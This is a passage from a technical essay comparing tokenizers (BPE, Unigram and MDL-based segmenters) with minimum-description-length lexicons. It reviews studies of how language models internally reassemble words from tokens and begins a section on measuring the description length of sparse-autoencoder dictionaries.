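A tokenizer can use more tokens but fewer bits than another if it relies heavily on a few very common tokens. At a vocabulary of 8,000, one of the likelihood-based tokenizers that Yavuz and colleagues trained used 2.7 per cent more tokens than BPE on the test text but 1.5 per cent fewer bits.

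In the eight-word corpus, the two objectives agree because whole words give both fewer tokens and fewer corpus bits than stems and endings at every n. Splitting words can be worthwhile only if it saves more lexicon bits than it adds in corpus bits. If BPE or Unigram has morpheme-like tokens for such a corpus, it is because the vocabulary was too small to hold the whole words. So a tokenizer's agreement with MDL segments is partly an accident of its vocabulary size.

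### Why the search matters as well

After the seventh merge in the example, joining walk and ed raises the corpus bits from 31.30n to 31.35n, although all six remaining merges together would lower them to 24n. A program that accepted a merge only if it shortened the description would therefore stop at stems and endings, even at n = 50, where whole words have the shorter total. A program that starts from whole words and cuts one at a time gets stuck in the same way, but at the opposite end.

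Yavuz and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in real tokenizers. BPE and Unigram differ in both objective and search, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The study therefore added the missing combinations: BottomUpLL merges like BPE but aims at likelihood, and TopDownComp prunes like Unigram but aims at a low token count. All four used the same text, the same preprocessing and the same vocabulary sizes. These are the English results at the largest vocabulary, with language models of about a billion parameters:

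| Tokenizer | Objective | Search | Tokens (millions) | Unigram bits (millions) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | token count | merging | 46.9 | 521.6 | 0.7790 |
| TopDownComp | token count | pruning | 50.3 | 548.4 | 0.7816 |
| BottomUpLL | likelihood | merging | 47.1 | 520.3 | 0.7803 |
| Unigram | likelihood | pruning | 55.5 | 555.2 | 0.7872 |

At this vocabulary size, merging gave both fewer tokens and fewer unigram bits than pruning, whichever objective the program used. Unigram needed 6.4 per cent more unigram bits than BPE, although it is designed to minimise them. At a vocabulary of 8,000, it needed slightly fewer than BPE. One possible reason is that Unigram only approximates the effect of deleting a token, which can change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. In a small test, calculating this effect exactly produced a vocabulary of 800 that shared 81.5 per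 cent of its entries with the approximate one.

The search also had more influence than the objective on which strings entered the vocabulary. In a five-language version of the experiment, BPE shared 80.5 per cent of its vocabulary with BottomUpLL, which has the same search, but only 37.0 per cent with TopDownComp, which has the same objective. BPE and Unigram shared 32.3 per cent. Since two standard tokenizers can overlap this little, an overlap of a third between a list of MDL segments and BPE's vocabulary isn't unusually low.

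The last column of the table gives bits per byte, which is a language model's total prediction loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. Merging did better on this measure in every setting except one, where the difference was negligible. No method was consistently better on tests of grammatical judgement.

The number of tokens a tokenizer produces affects every comparison of this kind, because bits per byte depends on it even before training. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers an untrained model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. It takes log₂ V bits to encode each token, so its bits per byte are log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. If two vocabularies are the same size, the one that cuts the text into fewer tokens therefore has lower bits per byte before training. At a vocabulary of 200,000, two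 published tokenizers differed by 0.88 bits per byte in this way. Trained models differ far less, but Unigram produces 18.5 per cent more tokens than BPE, which may explain some of its deficit in the table. Among 85 tokenizers tested with the same network, bits per byte also correlated only weakly with scores on four benchmarks, between +0.02 and −0.30. Bits per byte still measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer can encode a text, which is the relevant quantity here, but a small advantage doesn't show that one model is more capable than another.

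### Letting description length decide when to stop

BPE can do without a fixed budget if each merge has to pay for itself. Nouri (2026), in *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding*, splits the training text into three parts. The program uses 70 per cent of the text to rank pairs by how much more often they occur than chance would predict, and 15 per cent to check that the association also appears in fresh text. On the last 15 per cent, it accepts a merge only if

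bits saved in the text − bits for the larger vocabulary − bits for the merge rule > 0

Specifying the two tokens that the rule joins takes 20 bits when the vocabulary has about a thousand entries. This is a real two-part test, though the rest of the lexicon's description length is a standard statistical penalty for each extra token type, not the length of its spelling.

The program stopped by itself after 209 merges on a sample of 120,000 characters, 433 on 250,000 and 847 on 500,000. As with any MDL lexicon, a longer text justified more entries. When the program stopped on the largest sample, 1,890 pairs still passed the association check, but none would have shortened the description.

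Nouri also trained ordinary BPE with the same number of merges, 847, and trained a small language model on each tokenizer's output. The MDL tokenizer split the test text into about 4.5 per cent more tokens, but its model predicted the text better, at 3.24 bits per character against 3.35. The advantage of fewer tokens that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe would have favoured BPE, so it can't explain this result. A model trained with a third tokenizer, which used the ranking by association without the added checks, reached 3.29, so the ranking accounted for more than half of the improvement over BPE.

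These models support few firm conclusions because each had only about 2 million parameters and was trained for only 500 updates, with one random seed per tokenizer, and all three were still improving when training ended.

On much longer texts, a description-length test would probably allow far more merges. Going from 8,000 to 128,000 BPE entries saved about 104 million unigram bits on Yavuz and colleagues' test text of about 229 million bytes. Listing the additional entries at five bits a character would take only about 5 million bits. With a unigram code and a corpus of that size, the usual vocabulary limit seems to stop BPE before it has added all the long words and phrases that would save more bits than they take to list. The estimate depends on the code, since a language model that uses context can already achieve much of the same saving through prediction.

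### The cost of word boundaries

Most tokenizers can't learn phrases, whatever their budget, because a fixed rule cuts the text roughly at spaces and punctuation before training, and no token may cross a cut. De Marcken's program, which did learn phrases, had no such rule.

Du and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Token Boundaries*, measured how many extra tokens the rule causes. They used about 42 megabytes of Wikipedia in each of twelve languages and allowed vocabularies of 32,768 entries of up to 16 bytes, plus the single bytes. Finding the best vocabulary is hard, so they bounded the lowest possible token count by searching for good vocabularies and proving a limit that none could beat. The rule raises that lowest count by between 28.3 and 36.8 per cent for English and between 9.8 and 11.0 per cent for Chinese.

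With the boundary rule in place, BPE's English token count was at most 2.1 per cent above the optimum, so a better search for short token sequences would reduce it very little. Ordinary English is evidently far from the worst case in the hardness proofs. If BPE's tokens differ from MDL segments in English, the objective, the budget and the boundary rule are more likely causes than a failure to minimise the token count.

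Word boundaries are also unusually good places to cut. In a smaller experiment, Du and Chen kept the number and lengths of the pieces in each document but shuffled the order of the lengths, so the cuts fell in arbitrary places. This raised the lowest possible English token count by a further 47.1 to 53.5 per cent.

Removing the boundary rule saves tokens but seems to make prediction worse, at least in small models. Du and Chen fitted one vocabulary with the rule and one without it, then let both cut the text into the fewest possible tokens, even across spaces. They trained models with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on the same number of tokens, so the models using the vocabulary fitted without the rule saw more text. In the stricter version of the experiment, they chose the learning rates with two random seeds and evaluated with three others. Without the rule, bits per byte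 were higher in every language except Thai, where the difference was close to zero. The average increase across all 12 languages was 6.99 per cent, but only four of the differences were statistically significant after correction for testing 12 languages.

The penalty shrinks as models grow. In a separate English comparison with BPE, it fell from 18.3 per cent at 24 million parameters to 2.65 per cent at 387 million, so it may be negligible in models of the size that auditors usually examine. The experiment doesn't show that phrases are bad units. Its vocabularies contained whichever strings saved the most tokens, without counting the bits needed to spell them. An MDL lexicon would count those bits and so contain different phrases.

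An auditor comparing a tokenizer with MDL segments has to either give the segmenter the same boundaries as the tokenizer or allow phrases and count them separately. Otherwise, entries such as "united states" count as failures of the tokenizer's training, even though the boundary rule made them impossible. Some newer tokenizers do allow phrases. Du and Chen found that letting 10 per cent of the English vocabulary cross boundaries achieved 85.2 per cent of the token reduction they got by removing the rule.

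### Do tokens follow morphemes?

Studies of this question often use MorphScore, which Arnett and Bergen introduced in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024). The original version marks one morpheme boundary in each word of a list and scores the word 1 if the tokenizer cuts there and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of its other cuts. It leaves out words that the tokenizer keeps whole. A later version marks up to three pieces in a word and reports precision (the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct boundaries that the tokenizer finds). *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026), on Irish, notes the criticism that even the later version is too coarse for languages like Turkish, where a word can have several suffixes in a row.

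*Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (Stephen and Libovický, 2026) uses MorphAlign, which measures how consistently tokens go together with grammatical features of words, such as past tense or plural, and needs no marked boundaries. Creutz and Lagus similarly compared segments with a parser's labels. MorphAlign scores aren't percentages, and they are comparable only at equal vocabulary sizes. For example, BPE's average over ten languages fell from 1.45 with 4,000 vocabulary entries to 0.98 with 24,000.

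By either measure, tokens carry some information about morphemes. *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026) reports that BPE's boundaries matched morpheme boundaries better than random boundaries did in all 15 languages tested. But tokenizers in actual use can match morphemes poorly. In *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (2025), Llama 3's tokenizer had a precision of 0.11 for Bulgarian and 0.07 for Armenian.

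The most direct attempt to build a tokenizer from MDL segments is the Latent Core Tokenizer of Ali and colleagues. It cuts words using a Morfessor-style cost function that weights the lexicon bits by 1.5. The full version also cuts where the next letter is hard to predict, and sorts the pieces into prefixes, stems and suffixes to remove implausible ones. It then fills the vocabulary by repeatedly joining the neighbouring pieces that save the most tokens. In the paper's small example, the segments are "walk", "play", "ing" and "ed", and the first join makes "walking" a single token again. The published scores are therefore for tokens built by joining segments, rather than for the segments themselves.

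Ali and colleagues trained the tokenizer on 104 languages with a vocabulary of 200,000 and calculated MorphScore for the 65 languages with enough test words. The full version scored 0.521, BPE 0.441 and Unigram 0.311. A version with only the MDL step scored 0.488, so that step alone achieved more than half of the improvement over BPE. The full version also gives small languages more weight than the BPE baseline does, but this can't explain much of the gain, because a version without the extra weight still scored 0.517.

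The scores behind this average vary widely by language. The new tokenizer scored 0.736 to BPE's 0.280 in Hindi and 0.597 to 0.259 in Tamil, but BPE scored higher in English (0.845 to 0.690) and German (0.586 to 0.487). BPE's English score is less impressive than it seems, because BPE used only 1.14 tokens per English word in that study. It must therefore have left most words whole, and MorphScore as usually calculated ignores such words.

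Better alignment didn't reliably lead to better models. With all languages weighted equally, the model trained with the MDL-only tokenizer scored 32.84 per cent on a set of language tasks, and the one trained with BPE scored 32.81. The best full version reached 34.29, but Ali and colleagues trained only one small model per tokenizer, so part of that difference could be chance.

*MinGram* (Land, 2026) compared nine tokenizers, each with a separate vocabulary of 32,768 learned tokens for each language. The MorphAlign scores, averaged over English, German and Finnish, were 1.50 for Unigram and 0.71 for BPE. PathPiece, which produced the fewest tokens overall, had the lowest score, 0.54. BPE cut "spaceship" into sp + aces + hip, while Unigram cut it into space + ship. Unigram also made mistakes, cutting "outspoken" into outs + po + ken where BPE produced out + spoken.

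MinGram, the tokenizer that Land proposes, splits text into the fewest tokens its vocabulary allows and breaks ties by choosing the most probable segmentation. It scored 0.85. When Land replaced the probabilities with random numbers, the token count stayed the same, but 30 per cent of English words were segmented differently and the English score dropped from 0.57 to 0.34, the same as PathPiece's. Many segmentations of a text can have equally few tokens, so minimising the token count does not determine many of the boundaries.

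### Why the results for Unigram conflict

Unigram came last in the study by Ali and colleagues and first in Land's. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) argues for Unigram over BPE, but BPE did better in *Annotating and Inferring Compositional Structures in Numeral Systems Across Languages* (2025), which tested how well tokenizers split number words. BPE scored 0.51 and 0.61 at two levels of analysis, while Unigram scored 0.32 at both. Dedicated segmentation programs did much better than either.

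Part of the conflict could come from the scores measuring different things. MorphScore checks where a tokenizer cuts words, while MorphAlign checks whether its tokens correspond to grammatical features. A tokenizer that consistently cuts one letter too early would do badly on MorphScore but could do reasonably well on MorphAlign.

The studies also differ in their languages and vocabularies. Land trained a separate tokenizer for each language, while Ali and colleagues used one vocabulary for 104 languages. Sharing a vocabulary seems to hurt Unigram more than BPE. In experiments by Yavuz and colleagues, Unigram used 18.5 per cent more tokens than BPE in English alone and 39.6 per cent more when five languages shared the vocabulary.

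The most likely cause, though, is that these studies trained quite different tokenizers under the same name. In Land's English test, Unigram and BPE token counts differed by only 0.03 per cent. Ali and colleagues' Unigram used 52 per cent more tokens per English word than their BPE. Du and Chen's used about 57 per cent more with the boundary rule, and slightly fewer without it. Ali and colleagues used a standard byte-level trainer from the software company Hugging Face, while Land used an encoding that keeps tokens from breaking characters apart. Prediction results also disagree. Land trained 20 models per tokenizer and found Unigram slightly better than BPE, at 0.7127 bits per byte against 0.7138, but BPE did better in every such comparison in Yavuz and colleagues' English experiments.

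None of these studies isolates the cause of the conflict. Calculating both scores for both sets of tokenizers would show how much of it comes from the metric, and training both Unigram programs on the same text would show how much comes from the implementation. Until someone does this, it isn't safe to claim in general that Unigram follows morphemes or that it doesn't.

### How to judge a tokenizer against MDL segments

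An auditor can directly measure how well a particular tokenizer matches MDL segments. The segmenter and the tokenizer should run on the same text, treat spaces the same way, and count words the same way. Three measurements are useful, and they can lead to different conclusions.

Boundary precision and recall treat the MDL segments as the reference. If the segmenter cuts "northeastern" into north + eastern, Llama 2's n + ort + he + astern makes three wrong cuts and misses the correct one. Both measures are needed. The eight-word corpus has six MDL boundaries inside words when words are split. A tokenizer that cuts between all letters has perfect recall there, but only 6 of its 36 cuts are right. A whole-word tokenizer makes no wrong cuts but has a recall of zero. Words that the tokenizer leaves whole must therefore stay in the calculation, although MorphScore drops them. Random cuts give a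 lower limit for comparison, and the agreement between two runs of the MDL segmenter shows how much agreement is reasonable to expect.

Vocabulary overlap measures whether the same strings are available, not whether the tokenizer uses them. After seven merges on the eight-word corpus, BPE's vocabulary has 18 entries, made up of 11 letters and 7 merged tokens. All five MDL segments are among them but account for only 28 per cent of the vocabulary, yet the BPE and MDL programs cut every word identically. Overlap is better reported in both directions, with each entry weighted by how often it occurs in the text.

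The third measurement, excess bits, is how many more bits the lexicon and corpus take with the tokenizer's tokens than with the MDL segments. The auditor cuts the corpus with the tokenizer, lists the distinct tokens that occur, and calculates the lexicon and corpus bits with the same formulas as for the MDL segments. Including tokens that never occur in the corpus would make the excess larger, so a study should state whether it counts them. The excess can be negative, because the tokenizer may have a better lexicon than the one the segmenter found.

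A tokenizer that keeps all eight words whole misses all six boundaries whether n is 10 or 18. Its excess over stems and endings falls from 15 per cent at n = 10 to almost nothing at n = 18, where compression gives almost no reason to prefer either set of units.

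## Which units a language model assembles from its tokens

When a tokenizer splits a word badly, the model can still put the word back together at its last token, a process called detokenization. A mismatch between tokens and MDL segments therefore gives an auditor little information about the model's internal units.

Language models tolerate unusual token boundaries. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) gave models text split into valid tokens in ways the tokenizer would never choose. Stronger models were generally more robust, and performance fell as the splits moved further from the usual ones. But splitting text into single characters improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14 per cent. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this tolerance varies between languages and depends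 partly on how severely the tokenizer fragments text in each one.

Token boundaries that match morphemes don't seem necessary for producing correct word forms either. *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found that GPT-4, whose tokens match Arabic morphemes poorly, was better at forming new Arabic words than ALLaM, whose tokens match the morphemes well. The two models differ in much more than their tokenizers, so this doesn't show that such boundaries are useless.

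To find out which units a model builds, researchers have read words out of single activations, looked for places where information about separate tokens disappears, and swapped activations between words.

### Reading a word out of one activation

A tokenizer might cut "unhappiness" into un + h + appiness. As the model processes the last token, attention may bring information about "un" and "h" to that token's position. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the activation there identifies the whole word. They copied that activation into a second prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the input vector for X. If the model then wrote "unhappiness", that single vector must have held enough information to identify the word.

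This worked in 64 per cent of cases for words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits, when the activation came from layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32. It worked in at least one layer for 77.4 per cent of the words. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, which is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary but doesn't cover every word.

Words that are normally one token allow a more direct test. The study split them artificially and checked whether the activation at the last piece was closer to the whole word's input vector than to any other token's. At layer 15, this was true of more than 80 per cent of the words, compared with about 40 per cent with typos. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) split all the text into single characters. The best layers of three models recovered between 51.1 and 96.8 per cent of the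 usual tokens, depending on the model and dataset. These scores may be too high, because they count a token as recovered even if it appears at the wrong place in the text.

To test whether the model registers only that certain tokens often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues made nonwords by shuffling tokens between real words, keeping word endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier told words from nonwords with 89 per cent accuracy from the activation at the last token, but with only 61 per cent from the activation at the token before it. Co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the difference, because tokens in the middle of a word also occur regularly with their neighbours. The real words that the classifier rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism".

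The repetition test can give both false negatives and false positives. A model that fails it may have no unit for the word, or may only be unable to use the activation as an input. Passing doesn't prove that the word is a single unit, because a vector that stored "un", "h" and "appiness" separately could produce the same output. The model might also complete a common word from partial information, which would make common words look more like units than rare ones.

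In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) extended the test to parts of words. They checked whether the model could repeat each run of consecutive tokens in a word. For example, the name "Layla" is split into the tokens L + ay + la. "Lay" was recoverable in the first layer, at the token "ay", but the full name only in the fifth layer, at "la". Mehta and colleagues call this subword detokenization and found it in several languages, including English and Gujarati. Including parts of words gave two to three times as many new vocabulary items as whole words alone.

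So a model can represent subwords that its tokenizer lacks, but they needn't be stems or affixes. "Lay", for example, has nothing to do with the meaning of "Layla". The model processes text from left to right, so at "ay" the rest of the word isn't available yet, and the model may be combining whatever tokens have come so far. The test can also only find subwords that begin and end at token boundaries. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into n + ort + he + astern, and no run of those tokens spells "north", so the test can't find that stem there.

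### Where information about separate tokens disappears

Feucht and colleagues looked for a side effect of detokenization. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from one activation which token is at that position or near it. At the last token of a multi-token word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes became much less accurate over the first few layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not drop as sharply at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues call the sharp drop "erasure" and suspect that a representation of the whole word or name overwrites its separate tokens.

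They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens that ends at position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop between layers 1 and 9 in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. For each position t in the sequence, the sum looks at the two tokens before it (i = −1 and −2), adding δ(t, i) if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and subtracting it if the token lies outside. Llama-2-7b receives "Calgary" as Cal + g + ary. If information about "Cal" disappears at "g", the score of "Calgary" rises and the score of "gary" falls. To divide up a document, a program scores every possible sequence and keeps them in order from highest score to lowest, skipping any that overlap with those it has kept.

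For Llama-2-7b, this method found 1,808 multi-token sequences that occurred more than once in 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 44.9 per cent were whole words or named entities, such as "intermittently" and "North Dakota". The share was 29.68 per cent on the Pile, a mixed collection of text and code. For Llama-3-8b, it was 5 per cent on Wikipedia and 3 per cent on the Pile.

These percentages probably understate how many items are real lexical units, because they count ordinary phrases as failures. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary four times as large, so more words are single tokens and need no assembly. Its list contains phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", but also "an unincorpor" and "order of the NK", which are clearly not lexical units. No reference list exists for checking which of the other items the model really treats as units.

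The method also recovered only about 1.6 per cent of the multi-token words in the Wikipedia sample for Llama-2-7b and 0.1 per cent for Llama-3-8b, so a word's absence from the list is no evidence that the model lacks a unit for it. The erasure is unlikely to come from the probes having seen too few names in training, because the first and middle tokens of names didn't show the same sharp drop, and the names were about as rare in the probes' training data as other sequences.

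A model can still have access to a word's tokens after erasing them at one position. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two sets of attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, that work in parallel when a model copies text. One set copies token by token, and the other copies whole words by attending to their last tokens. The combined representation also keeps some information about a word's make-up. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that every layer preserves information about whether a word's meaning can be broken down into parts.

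### Swapping activations between words

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, changed activations to find out which parts of the model do the assembling. They began with words that are normally one token and cut each in two. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the activation at the last piece with the activation for the uncut word, near the end of the network:

canonicity = cosine similarity (split word, whole word)

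Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Splits with higher canonicity also tend to produce the same next-token prediction as the whole word more often. In Llama-2-7b, the most likely next token matched 78 per cent of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24 per cent of the time for the lowest fifth.

The splits that work for the model aren't always the grammatical ones. After ad + vanced, the model makes almost the same predictions as after the whole word "advanced". After advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The split sh + own has a canonicity of 0.96, while show + n has only 0.29. Busigin and Pinter picked these examples for their contrast, but the examples show that a boundary can suit a lexicon and still lead the model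 to the wrong predictions.

The main experiments used pairs of split words that share one token. For example, po + or has a canonicity of 0.91 and err + or only 0.48. Since the second token is the same in both, the difference must come from information that attention carries over from the first. In fo + lder (0.94) and fo + od (0.51), the first token is the same, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second. Most of this processing happens in a layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the activation at each position separately.

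Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching, copying the output of one component from the successful word's run into the failed word's run. They measured how far this moved the final activation towards the successful word. Zero per cent means no effect, and 100 per cent means that the patched run matches the successful word as well as that word's own run did.

When the first tokens differed, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second of 32 layers, counting from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than copying any other single component. When the second tokens differed, copying that output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore seems to bring a signal about the first token to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the token already there.

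Two controls support this reading. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8 per cent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter also tried the attention patch on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no assembly. On a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words.

Longer words take more layers to assemble, but not in proportion to their length. The activation at the last token contained enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The middle tokens help by passing along information from the first token.

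All twelve models in the study, from eight families, showed the same two stages, but at different depths. The table gives some of these depths for words split into two tokens. The patch here replaces the whole activation at the last token after a given layer, so its effect includes both attention and MLP.

| Model | Layers | Positional encoding | Gap closed at layer 1 | First layer to close 80% |
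|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | rotary | 82.8% | 1 |
| Llama-2-7b | 32 | rotary | 60.5% | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | rotary | 51.9% | 2 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 51.0% | 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | learned absolute | 4.0% | 5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 32 | learned absolute | 15.7% | 10 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | learned absolute | 2.3% | 7 |

A model tracks word order through positional encoding. Rotary encoding and ALiBi give the attention mechanism the distance between two tokens, while learned absolute encoding gives each position its own vector. The six rotary models needed 1 to 5 layers, and the five with learned absolute positions needed 5 to 10. GPT-J (rotary) and GPT-Neo (learned absolute) have the same tokenizer and training corpus, so neither can explain the difference between them, although GPT-J is larger. Busigin and Pinter suggest that attention can find the previous token more easily when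 it has relative distances, but they didn't test this.

GPT-2 small has learned absolute positions and only twelve layers. It wasn't among the twelve models, but if it resembles larger related models, a feature dictionary from its first few layers describes the model before it has finished assembling many words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found structure that supports detokenization in GPT-2's first attention layer, so the process may start early and finish late. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found no strict grouping of related word forms in the input vectors or first two layers of a small GPT-2. It warns that larger models may differ.

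Activations in an early layer can predict whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the activations of successful splits and of failed ones, then scored new words by their position along the line between the two averages. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. AUROC is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. The task was fairly easy because the study excluded the middle 60 per cent of splits and kept only clear successes and failures.

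The biggest limitation of canonicity is that it requires a single-token version of the word for comparison. It can show how a model rebuilds "poor", which is already a token in its vocabulary, but it can't test "northeastern" or "break a leg", which aren't. It also can't discover units that nobody thought to test.

### Is there a stored lexicon?

Busigin and Pinter argue that the inner lexicon is not a simple table in which the model looks up po + or and finds "poor". They multiplied the output of the layer 1 MLP by factors between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, and then declined. They would expect a simple lookup to have a threshold at which the word suddenly appears, but they found none.

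This evidence is weaker than it seems. The experiment changed the size of the MLP's output, and gradually scaling up a vector would gradually increase its effect even if the vector had been fetched whole from a table. A better test would vary the MLP's input and check whether its output jumps from one word to another.

The model assembles "poor" well from po + or, although the tokenizer normally keeps the word whole and training was therefore unlikely to produce a stored entry for that split. This is harder to reconcile with a simple lookup table.

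However, some MLP outputs encode particular words. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into stem and suffix and found the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word. Removing those outputs, in about 5 per cent of the layers, reduced recovery of the word from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number at random had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues call the lexicon "soft" because a word's representation combines several vectors and the model may retrieve it in more than one layer.

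A soft lexicon is awkward to compare with an MDL lexicon, which either contains a string or doesn't. Canonicity and erasure scores vary by degree, so a list of the model's units depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. It is safer to compare the scores with the number of bits each MDL segment saves.

### Do these units follow the MDL prediction?

MDL predicts which sequences are worth having as units. If x and y often occur next to each other, a separate entry for xy saves roughly

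c(xy) × log₂ [p(xy) / (p(x) p(y))] − bits for the entry

where c(xy) is how often the pair occurs and each p is a share of the text. Suppose that in a text of about a million segments "pick" and "walk" occur 512 times each and "up" 2,048 times. If "pick up" occurs 256 times, an entry saves 8 bits each time, or 2,048 bits in all, and takes only 40 bits to spell at five bits a character. If "walk up" occurs twice, an entry also takes 40 bits but saves only 2. Frequency and predictability both matter, and they multiply each other.

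The recovered items include phrases, whole words and parts of words. But no published study seems to have computed a minimum description length (MDL) lexicon and checked whether a model assembles the lexicon's segments, or whether the units a model assembles have the frequencies that MDL predicts.

The closest evidence for phrases comes from *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* (Houghton, Zhou and Pluth, 2026). The paper trained a classifier to recognise the preposition "up" from its activation, then applied it to phrases such as "pick up". If a model treats a phrase as one unit, the activation for "up" in that phrase should be less like that of the ordinary preposition. The analysis included each phrase's frequency and how predictable "up" was after the verb, to separate their effects.

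In OLMo-3 7B, tested on 4,081 different phrases, the classifier's score averaged 8.25. It fell by 1.00 for each standard deviation increase in log frequency and by 2.72 for each standard deviation increase in predictability. The score also fell with both in three smaller models, though predictability had a weaker effect. In those three, frequency and predictability slightly reinforced each other's effects, as expected under MDL, but in OLMo they didn't.

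These results suggest that the change from two units to one is gradual. A phrase one standard deviation above average on both measures would still score about 4.5 in OLMo, which means that the classifier assigns "up" a probability of about 99 per cent. The effects are also less certain than they first appear. When the classifier's training examples included words such as "cup" and "puppy", the frequency effect remained in all four models, but the predictability effect disappeared in one and reversed in another.

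A second study shows why traces of a stored phrase or word need to be compared with a baseline. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the representation of a word such as "walk" into what it shares across its uses, what it shares with other verbs, and what is specific to "walk" as a verb. The representations in all six language models had a specific part. But when small networks were trained on an artificial language with nothing specific to learn, a tiny specific part was still detectable in 45 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. An MDL lexicon wouldn't store information that could be predicted from the parts, so a trace like this doesn't show that the model has the kind of entry an MDL lexicon would contain.

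Frequency alone doesn't seem to identify a model's units well. Mehta and colleagues expanded a model's vocabulary in five heavily fragmented languages, using either words recovered from activations or strings chosen by BPE. The recovered words gave a better trade-off between reducing the number of tokens and preserving accuracy, even when both sets were initialized with the same simple kind of vector. However, BPE isn't an MDL method. The study also discarded candidates that occurred fewer than five times, so it can't show how often a string must occur before the model treats it as a unit.

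### How to run the missing check

A direct check would start with a model whose training text researchers can inspect. OLMo-3 7B is a reasonable choice because they can count strings in a closely related public corpus. They would compute an MDL lexicon from a sample of that text, with phrases allowed, and repeat the search to find the stable segments. They would also record how many bits each candidate saves, including rejected candidates.

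The next step is to control for frequency. Researchers would pair each stable segment with a sequence that is not in the lexicon but occurs equally often and has the same number of characters and tokens. For example, they could pair a real phrase with a common sequence that straddles two phrases. They would then run the repetition test and compute the erasure score on both, in natural sentences. If the MDL segments are no easier to recover than their partners, their apparent match with the model's units is probably just due to frequency.

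Even a clear difference wouldn't be conclusive, because equally frequent strings can still differ in how predictable their last token is. The analysis should therefore test whether bits saved predict recovery better than frequency and predictability do when entered as separate predictors. Running the tests on shuffled nonwords would show how often they succeed without a real unit. A lexicon from an unrelated corpus would be another baseline, since it should predict the model's units less well than a lexicon from the model's own training text.

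Testing for stems and affixes requires a language other than English, because English endings such as "ed" and "ing" are usually single tokens already, which leaves the model nothing to assemble. Hungarian, one of the fourteen languages that Mehta and colleagues studied, would be more informative. Its words can carry several suffixes in a row, a structure that Creutz and Lagus designed their segmenter to handle, and its text takes about twice as many tokens as the same content in English. Neither test can find segments that begin or end inside a token, so those would have to be counted separately.

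## How to measure the description length of a feature dictionary

Researchers can train SAEs with 5,000 or 500,000 features on the same activations, so they have to choose a dictionary before comparing its features with text segments. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the dictionary that gives the activations the shortest description length, which they call an MDL-SAE.

### The procedure

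The method has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance, the largest acceptable loss. This can be the SAE's reconstruction error, or the language model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations.
2. Train SAEs with different numbers of features and different L0, and keep those within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely, stopping when further rounding would push the loss past the tolerance.
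4. Calculate the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

The entropy of a feature is the average number of bits per token that an ideal code needs to send its strength, counting the many tokens where the strength is zero. For a feature that can only be on or off, and is on for a share p of tokens, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

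A feature active on a tenth of tokens takes 0.47 bits per token, and one active on a thousandth takes 0.011. Rare features therefore add very little to the sum, and features that are never active add nothing.

The choice of dictionary depends on the tolerance for reconstruction error, because the dictionary that needs the fewest bits for a rough copy of the activations may not need the fewest for an accurate one. It also depends on which SAEs the researcher trained, so an MDL-SAE gives the shortest code only among those SAEs.

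### Bits per token in GPT-2 small

A rougher calculation needs only three numbers:

bits per token ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

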